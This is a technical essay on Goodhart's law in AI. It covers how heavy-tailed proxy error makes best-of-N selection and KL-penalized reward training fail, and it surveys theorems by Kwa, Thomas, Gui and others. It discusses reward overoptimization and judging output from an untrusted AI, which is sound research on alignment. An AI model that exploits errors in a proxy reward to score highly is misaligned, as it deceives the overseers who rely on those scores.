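# Heavy-tailed proxy error, and whether approximately matching concepts survive strong optimization

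## Proxies, selection and the tails of an error distribution

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse when policymakers use them to control the economy. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence when engineers train a system to maximize a score that only approximates what they want. Engineers almost never have an exact measure, so the law alone is of little use to them. They need to know how good the approximation must be, and in what sense, for strong optimization to still produce what they want.

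Suppose an AI has learned a concept of a good plan that matches human judgement on almost every ordinary plan, and it then searches for the plan it rates highest. Plans are worth between 0 and 10 points, and the AI rates them all correctly except for one in a million, which are worthless but get a rating of 100. The average error over all plans is 0.0001 points, and someone who checked a few thousand plans would probably notice nothing. But a search of ten million plans will include about ten of the bad ones on average, and the AI will choose a worthless plan unless the search misses them all, which has a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

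A sloppier AI that misrates every plan by half a point, up or down, has an average error 5,000 times as large, yet the plan it picks is never more than one point worse than the best plan in the search. So average error is a poor guide to what a search will find. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem "Goodhart's curse". *Goodhart's Curse* explains that even a measure that is locally an unbiased estimate of human values goes wrong under optimization, because the optimizer seeks out the places where the measure overestimates them.

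### Targets, proxies and bits of selection

The target, V, is the quantity one wants to be high. The proxy, U, is the measured or learned quantity that the optimizer maximizes in its place, and the error is the difference, X = U − V. A worthless plan with a rating of 100 has V = 0, U = 100 and X = 100. (Some authors flip the sign: the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy.)

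The base distribution is the distribution of outcomes before any optimization. For a language model, it is the distribution of outputs before reward training. If the model at that stage answers a question correctly 70 times in 100, a correct answer has a base probability of 0.7.

Optimization then shifts weight toward outcomes with high proxy values. In the simplest model, described by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, the optimizer chooses a threshold and allows only the states whose proxy value reaches it. One can measure the strength of this selection in bits, where b bits keep the top 2^(−b) fraction of the base distribution, ranked by proxy value. Out of 1,024 plans, 3 bits leave the 128 with the highest proxy values and 10 bits leave one. Language model engineers often use a similar method called best-of-N, which draws N samples and keeps the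 one with the highest proxy value. Best-of-16 is equivalent to roughly 4 bits.

### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre, and the two AIs above differ in the tails of their errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that e^(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t above 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. The exponential distribution with P(X > x) = e^(−x) is light-tailed, because multiplying e^(−x) by e^(x/2) gives e^(−x/2), which goes to zero.

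The definition concerns a limit, but the differences are already enormous at moderate values.

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 20 | Extra bits to get from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7.6 × 10^(−24) | 2.8 × 10^(−89) | 217 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.5 × 10^(−5) | 2.1 × 10^(−9) | 14 |
| Power law (Student t, exponent 2) | 1 in 203 | 1 in 803 | 2 |

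The normal figures come from *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008), which calculated them after the finance chief of Goldman Sachs described the losses of August 2007 as 25-standard-deviation moves, several days in a row. The 1 in 203 figure is from Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), and the other entries follow from the tail formulas. This power law has infinite variance, so it shares a scale with the normal distribution but not a standard deviation. Taleb discusses the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, some of whose partners blamed its 1998 collapse on a "10 sigma" event. He argues that anyone who thought there was even a one-in-ten-billion chance that the data were not normal should, after seeing such an event, conclude that they are not.

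The last column matters most for an optimizer. Doubling an already extreme value takes another 217 bits of selection under a normal distribution, which is far beyond any search. Under the power law it takes 2 bits, or four times as many samples.

A proxy is the sum of target and error, and tails also determine how a large sum arises. Suppose two independent draws from the same distribution add up to 20. If the distribution is normal, the split 10 and 10 is e^100 times as likely as 20 and 0. If it is exponential, every split is equally likely. With the power law in the table, 20 and 0 is about 47 times as likely as 10 and 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that, in general, a large sum of two heavy-tailed draws is usually due to a single extreme draw. If target and error are both heavy-tailed, a very high proxy score may therefore be nearly all target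 or nearly all error.

### KL divergence

Much of the work on this subject uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how close two distributions are. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of log(P/Q) under P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Suppose a model gives reply A 99% of the time and reply B 1% of the time, and after training it gives B 10% of the time. With P as the trained model and Q as the original, the divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.01), or 0.144 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.071 nats, so the direction matters. If the original model never gave reply B, the first divergence would be infinite, while the second would still be finite.

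KL divergence is also an average, so it can be small even when the probability of a rare reply changes by a large factor. If training raises the probability of reply B from one in a million to one in a thousand, B becomes a thousand times more likely, but the trained model's divergence from the original is only 0.006 nats.

Keeping only the top 2^(−b) of a distribution multiplies the probability of everything that remains by 2^b, so the KL divergence of the result from the base is exactly b bits. The divergence for best-of-N is slightly lower than for keeping the top 1/N. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and about 10 nats for N = 60,000, the largest N they tried. They warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize, since reinforcement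 learning in their experiments produced far more of it than best-of-N did. They add that a small but well-aimed change to a model could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2017 that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, and he refined them in a paper with David Manheim. In the regressional kind, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. In the extremal kind, selection pushes outcomes into a region where the usual relation between proxy and target no longer holds. In the causal kind, someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link to the target, like a teacher who raises grades by changing them in the register. In the adversarial kind, other agents undermine the proxy while pursuing their own goals. The standard example is the (possibly legendary) colonial bounty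 on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. That may well be right about Goodhart's law, but the mathematics of selection applies most directly to the regressional and extremal kinds, because only these two need selection alone, without an intervention or an opponent.

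### Regressional Goodhart: the normal case

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the method works to a degree, but the selected team will be worse than one would expect from the general trend.

The size of the shortfall is easy to calculate when everything is normal. Let V and X be independent normal variables with mean zero and variances σV² and σX², and let U = V + X. Look for a number k such that V − kU has no correlation with U. The covariance of V − kU with U is σV² − k(σV² + σX²), which is zero when k = σV²/(σV² + σX²). Jointly normal variables without correlation are independent, so learning that U = u tells one nothing about V − kU, whose mean stays at zero. Hence

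E[V | U = u] = u·σV²/(σV² + σX²).

With equal variances, a proxy score is on average half target and half error, whether the score is 2 or 200. Someone who knows the variances can avoid disappointment by multiplying every score by k, but this doesn't change the ranking of the options or the choice. On average, the target still rises linearly with the proxy, but more slowly. Thomas and Kwa describe such a proxy as "inefficient, but it's not doomed" in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023).

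The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If target and error are independent and normal, each with variance 1, choosing the best of 1,000 by the proxy yields an average target value of 2.29, compared with 3.24 when choosing by the target itself. The ratio is the same for any number of draws N. The average maximum of N normal draws grows without limit as N grows, so the average target value of the option chosen by the proxy does too.

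The normal model also describes some current training rather well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models, which are networks that learn from pairwise comparisons to score a language model's answers. A larger reward model supplied the labels and stood in for the truth. They found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This law fit the results closely (R² of 97 to 99%), and it also holds for choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons.

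Still, the formula depends on the distributions being normal, not just on their variances. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, the target is normal with variance 1, and the proxy equals the target plus or minus 10, with even odds. If the error were normal with the same variance of 100, the draw with the highest proxy value out of 1,000 would have an average target value of only 0.32. With the plus-or-minus-10 error, the selected draw is the best of the 500 or so that received the +10, and its average target value is about 3.04. This error barely lowers the target value of the selected draw because it can never exceed 10.

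### Extremal Goodhart: where the old relation stops

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the "gold" standard, as Aouad and colleagues later did, and optimized against a smaller proxy model. The gold score first rose and then fell. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors cannot by itself make the target fall as the proxy rises, so they inferred that either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work. They thought extremal Goodhart was mainly responsible.

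Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In one, model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplified model that was accurate only in the region where it was fitted. A typical instance is a low-degree polynomial fitted where the higher-order terms are too small to notice. For example, if an answer's quality depends on its length s as V = s − 0.01s² and the proxy is U = s, the two differ by at most 0.25 for lengths up to 5. An optimizer that increases length improves quality until s = 50, where V peaks at 25. Quality then falls to zero at length 100 and −200 at length 200, while the proxy keeps rising. Length is a realistic variable to use here, since Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments their optimized models wrote very long answers even where a short one would have been preferable.

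The other case is a change of regime, where the process that generates the data differs beyond some boundary. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. A model that fits perfectly below that boundary can still mislead anyone who uses it to find the windiest altitude. Improving the fit at low altitude would not help, whereas a better-fitting curve would have fixed the example about length.

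*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The regressional shortfall is present even under slight selection, so one can estimate it from ordinary data. An extremal failure may be undetectable under weak optimization and then appear abruptly as optimization gets stronger.

When the error is heavy-tailed, even regressional Goodhart can remove all the benefit of selection. Thomas and Kwa call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, and they show that it can happen under strong enough selection when the error is independent of the target and only the shape of its tail is changed. A reviewer of their post found the independence assumption implausible. The reviewer pointed out that smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more inanimate figures than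 humans, and that this kind of error does not behave like random noise.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the proxy and the target. One question to test against the evidence is therefore which errors make selection on the proxy fail, and in particular whether a light tail is still enough to prevent failure when the error depends on the target.

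The other question is whether a small average error rules out the fatal errors. Some of the hoped-for guarantees about shared concepts are averages. Those for approximate natural latents (variables that can be recovered from any one observed part of a system and that, once known, make the parts independent of each other) are bounds on KL divergence. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the average error is at most c under the base distribution, and the optimizer picks at random from the top fraction f, then the expected overestimate is at most c/f. For the AI at the start, c was 0.0001, so picking from its top millionth gives a bound of 100 points, which is exactly how far it overrates those plans. Each further bit of selection halves f and doubles the bound, so an average guarantee can survive a serious search only if its bound starts out extremely small or it controls more than the average.

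## Theorems on selection when the error is independent of the target

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa assume only that the target V and the error X are independent under the base distribution, and that optimization means picking at random from the outcomes whose proxy value U = V + X reaches a threshold t. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this could describe a satisficing agent, which takes a random action from those it considers acceptable. They ask what happens to the average target value of the outcomes that reach the threshold, E[V | U ≥ t], as t goes to infinity.

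An outcome with target value v survives a threshold t only if its error is at least t − v. Selection therefore favours outcomes with V = 3 over outcomes with V = 0 by a factor of P(X > t − 3)/P(X > t), whose size depends heavily on the tail of the error. With standard normal error and a threshold of 10, the factor is about 170 billion. With exponential error of mean 1, it is e^3, or about 20, at every threshold above 3. With a power law where P(X > x) = 1/x², it is 2.04 at a threshold of 10, 1.06 at 100 and 1.006 at 1,000. Surviving a high threshold is therefore very strong evidence of a good outcome under normal error but almost no evidence under the power law.

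### Heavy-tailed error: the benefit of selection disappears

Kwa and colleagues prove that E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V], its value without any selection, if three conditions hold:

- The target has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, meaning that P(X1 + X2 > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 for two independent draws X1 and X2 of the error.
- The target's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor, meaning that t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

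The second condition requires, in effect, that a large sum nearly always comes from a single large draw. It is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, but heavy-tailed distributions that fail it are hard to construct. Lognormal distributions, power laws and distributions with tails like e^(−x^a), with a between 0 and 1, all satisfy it.

The proof treats E[V | U ≥ t] as an average over the base distribution in which each value v has the weight P(X > t − v)/P(X > t). It divides the possible values of V into four regions, using a boundary h(t) that goes to infinity with t, but so slowly that the error's tail is nearly flat between t − h(t) and t + h(t). Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with t = 25 and h(t) = 4:

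- Values of V below −4 are rare to begin with, and they survive only with an error above 29.
- Between −4 and 4, all weights are close to 1, so selection barely changes the distribution of V. As t grows, this region comes to hold almost all of the probability, and its average approaches E[V].
- Between 4 and 21, target and error must both be fairly large. Under a subexponential error this is so much rarer than one large error that the region's contribution vanishes, even though its values of V can be nearly as large as t.
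- Above 21, the target clears the threshold almost unaided. These are the outcomes one wants, but the third condition makes them rarer than large errors by more than a factor of t, which outweighs their value of roughly t.

If the target has a maximum, P(V > t) is zero for large t, so the third condition holds. Any subexponential error then removes the whole benefit of selection in the limit. A language model with a finite context has finitely many possible outputs, so its errors have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

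### When both tails are heavy

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains geometrically why light tails favour an even split between target and error and heavy tails favour a lopsided one. In a plot of error against target, contours connect points of equal probability density, and all points with the same proxy value lie on a diagonal. If both tails fall like e^(−x^c) with c above 1, the contours bulge outward, and the most probable point on the diagonal lies between its ends. At c = 1 the contours run along the diagonal, and below 1 they bend inward, so the most probable points are at its two ends.

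For densities that fall like e^(−√x), a proxy value of 100 is about 63 times as likely to come from one component alone as from an even split. If target and error have the same distribution, each is the large component half the time, and selection works quite well. If the target's values are half as large, the error is about 46 times as likely as the target to exceed 100, and about 2,800 times as likely to exceed 400. At a threshold of 400, large targets then add about 400/2,800, or 0.14, to the average, and this contribution goes to zero as the threshold rises. A factor of two in scale therefore decides whether strong selection works here, though it would hardly matter with normal distributions.

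With power laws, a slightly lighter target tail isn't enough to bring the average target among survivors back to its base value. Suppose the error X and the target V satisfy P(X > x) = x^(−2) and P(V > v) = v^(−2.5) for values above 1, so that at threshold t the target's tail is lighter by a factor of only √t. At a threshold of 100, about one survivor in 11 is there because of a large target, and those targets average about 167, which keeps the overall average near 17. At a threshold of 10,000, only one survivor in 101 has a large target, yet the overall average is about 167. The average grows without limit as the threshold rises, but the typical survivor is nearly all error, so someone who runs one search and acts on the result once would probably be disappointed. If the target's exponent were 3.5 instead of 2.5, the average would return to its base value.

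When the target has the much heavier tail, the same theorem applies with the roles of target and error exchanged. In the limit of strong selection, the average error returns to its value without selection, and the entire increase in the proxy comes from the target.

Thomas and Kwa asked whether people could get useful alignment research from an AI they don't trust by having it produce many documents and keeping those that human judges rate highly. They model this as drawing a random 10,000-bit document and conditioning on a high rating. Nobody knows how heavy the tail of research quality is, so they conclude that it is safest to make the judges' errors light-tailed. They connect this to a disagreement among alignment researchers about whether evaluating proposals is much easier than producing them, with John Wentworth on one side and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike on the other. They concede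 that training a model is not simply conditioning, because the training method is itself biased toward certain solutions.

### Light-tailed error: the target grows without limit

The positive theorem requires the error's tail to be thinner than every exponential, specifically that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero. If the target also has a finite mean and no upper bound, E[V | U ≥ t] goes to infinity as t grows. The theorem does not restrict the target's tail further, so it holds even if large target values are far rarer than large errors.

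The proof compares survivors with V below some level, say 50, to those with V above 51. Everything in the lower group needs an error above t − 50, while an error of t − 51 is always enough in the upper group. As t grows, errors above t − 50 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t − 51, so the lower group becomes negligible relative to the upper one, however rare targets above 51 were at the start. The few survivors below 50 can't lower the average much either, since selection favours higher values of V within that group too. The average V therefore eventually exceeds 50, and the same argument works for any other level.

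The condition on the ratio also rules out errors whose tails fall in large jumps. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical sequel to Thomas and Kwa's post, points out that with such errors the average target may have no limit as the threshold rises. Suppose the error can only be 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. An error of 1,000 is enough to meet a threshold just below 1,000, but a threshold of 1,500 requires either another 500 from the target or an error of 10,000. With suitable probabilities, the average target swings up and down forever.

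Exponential error falls between the two theorems because its ratio P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) is constant. If the error is exponential with mean 1 and the target is standard normal, selection at a high threshold reweights the target's distribution roughly in proportion to e^v at each value v. The result is approximately a normal distribution with mean 1, and raising the threshold further barely changes it.

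### Targets with a maximum

Many targets have an upper limit. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them, and selection cannot make it more than correct. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with one formula that contains all three behaviours.

They use the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density p falls, ψ(x) = −d/dx log p(x), which they call the hazard slope. For normal error with standard deviation σ it is x/σ², which goes to infinity. For Laplace error, which has an exponential tail on each side of zero, it is 1/b at every positive x, where b is the scale. For a Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom it is about (ν + 1)/x at large x, which goes to zero. Let λ be the limit. If the error is independent of the target and has a positive, reasonably smooth density, the average target of an outcome with proxy value s approaches

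m(λ) = E[V·e^(λV)]/E[e^(λV)]

as s grows. This is the mean of the base distribution after a tilt, in which each value v has its probability multiplied by e^(λv) before everything is rescaled to sum to 1. With λ = 0 nothing changes and the result is the base mean. As λ goes to infinity, the result goes to the highest value the target can take.

The tilt arises because a high score can come from either the target or the error. If the target is one unit higher, the error can be one unit smaller for the same score s, which makes that score more likely by a factor of roughly e^ψ(s). Only the best outcomes remain plausible if this factor grows without limit as s increases, while a high score carries no information about the target if the factor shrinks to 1.

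Suppose an answer is equally likely to be wrong (V = 0) or right (V = 1). The odds that an answer with score s is right are p(s − 1)/p(s). For standard normal error, these odds are e^(s − 1/2). For Laplace error of scale 1, they are e at every score above 1, a probability of e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. The table shows the probability that the answer is right. The Student t error in the table has 3 degrees of freedom.

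| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9999% | 73% | 51% |
| Limit | 100% | 73% | 50% |

Under the Student t error, an answer that scores 2 has a higher average target than one that scores 100. Gui and colleagues show that the average target never falls as the score rises, whatever the base distribution of a bounded target, if and only if the error's density is log-concave, which means that its hazard slope never decreases. Normal, Laplace and logistic errors meet this condition, but heavy-tailed errors do not.

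### How large a search has to be

These limits hold as the score goes to infinity, but a real search draws a finite number N of samples. Best-of-N depends mainly on roughly the top 1/N of the score distribution. At N = 64, the highest-scoring sample is above the 99th percentile nearly half the time.

For a Student t error and a bounded target, the advantage of best-of-N over a random pick eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν). With ν = 3, halving the remaining advantage takes 8 times as many samples. With ν = 30 it takes 2^30 times as many, or about a billion. At N = 512 the factor N^(−1/ν) is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. Both errors are heavy-tailed, and under both the expected target value eventually returns to the base mean, but an engineer who never draws more than a few hundred samples needn't worry about the error with ν = 30. Knowing that an error is heavy-tailed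 is therefore not enough to predict a failure at a given N.

With very heavy tails, the decline starts at a small N. For answers that are equally likely to be right or wrong, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3, and 22 to 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the scale of the error from 1 to 3 mostly lowers the peaks and hardly changes the N at which they occur.

With normal error, by contrast, the target value of the selected sample approaches the maximum as the number of samples N grows, but it does so slowly. If the target's distribution is continuous up to its maximum, the remaining gap typically shrinks like 1/√(2 ln N), so going from 100 samples to 10,000 reduces it by a factor of only about 1.4.

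### Making the error smaller

Dividing a heavy-tailed error by 100 keeps its shape but makes the proxy far more accurate by any ordinary measure. In the example with right and wrong answers, a Student t error with 3 degrees of freedom gives a correlation between proxy and target of 0.28 at scale 1 and 0.9994 at scale 0.01. The table shows how often best-of-N returns a right answer at each scale, calculated from the same model.

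| Samples | Error scale 1 | Error scale 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One million | 51% | 93% |
| One billion | 50.1% | 58% |
| One trillion | 50.0% | 51% |

With the smaller error, the failure takes 100^3, or a million, times as many samples to appear, but it still happens. At large x the hazard slope is about 4/x for either scale, so an answer that scores 100 is right about 51% of the time in both cases, although such scores are a million times rarer when the error is smaller.

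A factor of a million is still useful. With a normal error whose standard deviation is 100, selection gives the right answer every time in the limit, but the best of 1,000 samples is right only about 51% of the time. The heavy-tailed proxy is right more than 99.9% of the time at 1,000 samples, yet someone who compared only the limits would choose the normal one. The limits show that a closer match on average does not by itself protect against an arbitrarily strong search. It allows more samples to be drawn before selection fails, and how many more depends on the tail.

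An error can also have a small average because large errors are rare, as with the AI that misrated one plan in a million. Gui and colleagues consider an error that follows a normal distribution except in a small fraction η of cases, where it follows a power law. For any η above zero, the average target returns to the base mean in the limit. With N samples, the contamination can change the result by at most N·η times the range of the target. If η is one in a billion, a test with 1,000 samples would differ from the uncontaminated case by at most a millionth of the range, which no experiment would detect. So tests showing that best-of-N keeps improving up to some number of samples can never rule out a decline at larger numbers. Conclusions about larger searches require an independent reason to believe something about the tail.

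### Correlation among the selected outcomes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also model the proxy as the sum of the target and an independent error, but they study the correlation between proxy and target within the top fraction α of outcomes, ranked by the proxy. In their weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation goes to zero, and in the strong form it becomes negative.

When the target is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation becomes exactly zero at a finite selection threshold. With an average error of 0.1, this happens once only the top 10% remain. Stricter selection then leaves the average target at 0.90, the plateau given by Gui and colleagues' formula for λ = 10.

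When the target and error are both normal, the correlation also goes to zero, but extremely slowly. It remains substantial until α is roughly e^(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the target. For ε = 0.1 this is about 72 bits of selection. Even then, the average target keeps rising in proportion to the proxy, and the correlation falls because the selected scores lie closer together. A correlation near zero among the selected candidates is therefore weak evidence that selection has stopped raising the target.

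If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the correlation between proxy and target becomes negative under strong selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for thick-tailed errors is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of outcomes, where ρ is the correlation over all outcomes. Under this rule, one could select about the top half with ρ = 0.9 and the top 14% with ρ = 0.99, while selecting the top 1% would require ρ = 0.99995. With normal error and ρ = 0.99, they estimate that the correlation fades when about one in 50 billion outcomes is kept. The smallest fraction one can safely select can thus differ by a factor of several billion between two proxies with the same correlation.

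Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the gap between proxy and intention is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. Those conditions don't seem that narrow when the error is independent of the target, since every log-concave density meets them. The argument is stronger if the error depends on the target, as it probably does in most real systems.

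### Why the result is never worse than random

When the error is independent of the target, the average target of the selected outcomes cannot fall below the base mean, so even the strong form of Goodhart's law does harm only relative to selecting less. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves this. If the error is fixed at x, U ≥ t means V ≥ t − x. Because the error is independent of the target, this condition only removes the lower part of V's unconditional distribution, which cannot lower the mean. This holds for every x, so it also holds on average over x. The same reasoning applies to best-of-N, because a sample with a given error is selected only if its target exceeds some cutoff set by that error and the scores of the other samples.

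Without independence, the proof fails at the step where x is fixed. If large errors occur mainly on bad outcomes, then V has a worse distribution when x is large, and the selected outcomes can be worse than random ones.

A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that "catastrophic" is a strange word for ending up where one started. Thomas and Kwa replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model that loses all its skill at one task after training on another, but doesn't become much worse than random at it. They added that they had not studied cases where the target falls to minus infinity because this cannot happen under their assumptions.

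The same assumptions explain why they classify the failure as regressional. The error has the same distribution at every value of the target, so the relation between the two stays fixed, whereas in an extremal failure it would change. The outcome still looks like an extremal failure, because the average target first rises with selection and falls only later, possibly beyond any sample anyone has drawn. With a heavy-tailed error, ordinary data may show a correlation of 0.9994 and no sign of the problem.

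## Theorems on training with a KL penalty

Best-of-N only filters a language model's outputs, whereas reward training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers start from a base model, fit a reward model to people's judgements of sample answers, and then adjust the base model so that its answers score higher. The reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores may be badly wrong on very different ones. Engineers therefore penalize the trained model for moving away from the base model. Kwa and colleagues regard the penalty's main purpose as keeping the model among outputs where the reward's errors are small, and they ask whether it can do this.

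### What the objective asks for

The usual objective is to maximize

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where π0 is the base model, π is the trained model (its "policy", or rule for choosing outputs), and E[U] is the average proxy reward of π. Each nat of divergence costs β points of reward, so a smaller β permits stronger optimization. Engineers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value.

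The model in the earlier example gives reply A 99% of the time and reply B 1% of the time. If B scores one point more than A and β = 0.417, the best policy gives B 10% of the time. This raises the average reward by 0.09 points. The KL divergence is 0.144 nats, so the penalty is 0.417 × 0.144, or 0.06 points. Raising B's share further would increase the penalty by more than the reward.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the general solution as a lemma in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. The best policy multiplies the base probability of every output by e^(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, e^(1/0.417) is 11, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 1 to 9. The lemma requires e^(U/β) to have a finite mean under the base model. If U is heavy-tailed, that mean is infinite for every penalty weight β,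 and the objective has no maximum.

### Heavy tails: a large rise for almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, any number M and any ε above 0, there is a distribution P whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from Q is less than ε. Q can be the distribution of the proxy reward U under the base model, shifted so that its mean is zero.

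The proof constructs P by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability that U exceeds t from its base value q to c/t, where c is a constant larger than M. It multiplies the probability of everything above t by one common factor and scales down the probability of everything below t by another, so that the total stays 1.

The change moves a probability of c/t − q from below t, where the average is at most zero, to above t, where the average is more than t. The mean therefore rises by more than (c/t − q)·t = c − tq. Since Q has a finite mean, tq goes to zero as t grows, so for large t the rise is at least about c.

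Within each region all probabilities change by the same factor, so the divergence has only two terms:

KL = (1 − c/t)·ln[(1 − c/t)/(1 − q)] + (c/t)·ln[(c/t)/q].

The first term goes to zero because 1 − c/t and 1 − q both go to 1. The second is at most (c/t)·ln(1/q) once t is larger than c. Because the tail is heavy, for every a above 0, q is eventually larger than e^(−a·t), so ln(1/q) is less than a·t and the second term is less than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero while the mean stays at least about c higher.

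Suppose P(U > x) = x^(−3) for x > 1, so that the mean reward under the base model is 1.5, and let c = 10. Outputs with reward above t have an average reward of 1.5t, so the mean rises by about 15 rather than 10.

| Threshold t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | Rise in mean | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
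| One million | 10^(−18) | 1 in 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |
| One billion | 10^(−27) | 1 in 100 million | 15.0 | 0.0000004 |

If the base distribution is exponential with mean 1, the smallest KL divergence that raises the mean by 15 is 15 − ln 16, or about 12 nats, and an exponential distribution with mean 16 achieves it. The construction from the proof gives a larger divergence, which approaches 15 nats rather than zero as t grows, because ln(1/q) equals t here. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, raising the mean by 15 requires at least 112.5 nats.

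The mean can also go to infinity while the divergence goes to zero along a single sequence of distributions. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, raising the chance of exceeding t to t^(−0.8) instead of c/t. The tail beyond t then contributes roughly t^(0.2) to the mean, which grows slowly but without limit.

The effect also occurs outside training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, construct a search that picks the best of n candidates with a small probability and otherwise picks one at random. They use mutual information to measure how much the choice depends on the candidates' values. This is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution of choice and values and one in which the choice is independent of the values. Suppose the probability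 that a value exceeds x is e^(−√x), and the search picks the best candidate with probability 1/ln n. Going from a million candidates to a trillion raises the average value of the chosen one from about 17 to about 31, but raises the mutual information only from 0.74 to 0.84 nats. As n increases further, the average value grows without limit while the mutual information stays below 1 nat.

### Light tails: a small divergence means a small change

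Theorem 2 gives the opposite result for light tails. If a quantity is light-tailed under the base distribution, its mean is bounded under any distribution within a bounded KL divergence of the base, and the change in its mean goes to zero as the divergence does.

Kwa and colleagues argue from the shape of the optimal distribution and from continuity, but an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan also gives the size of the change. For a target V with mean zero under the base distribution Q, and for every λ above 0,

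E_P[V] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^(λV)])/λ.

To see why, we tilt Q by multiplying each probability by e^(λV) and rescaling. The divergence of P from this tilted distribution is KL(P‖Q) − λE_P[V] + ln E_Q[e^(λV)]. A divergence can't be negative, and rearranging gives the inequality.

If V is normal with standard deviation σ, then ln E_Q[e^(λV)] is λ²σ²/2, and the best choice of λ gives a bound of σ√(2·KL). Shifting the mean of the normal distribution attains this bound exactly. Apart from some contrived tails, other light-tailed quantities also have a finite E_Q[e^(λV)] for some λ > 0, so the bound is finite. Setting λ to √KL makes the bound go to zero as the divergence does. Under a heavy tail, E_Q[e^(λV)] is infinite for every λ > 0, so the inequality gives no finite bound.

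The 0.0003 nats that raised the mean by 15 under the power law can therefore raise the mean of a standard normal quantity by at most 0.024. 10 nats can raise it by at most about 4.5.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a bound of the same √KL form for every reward that is sub-Gaussian under the base model, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution. This fits the square-root growth that Aouad and colleagues measured. He also derives a bound on the true reward from the bound on the proxy reward by subtracting a term for the proxy's errors.

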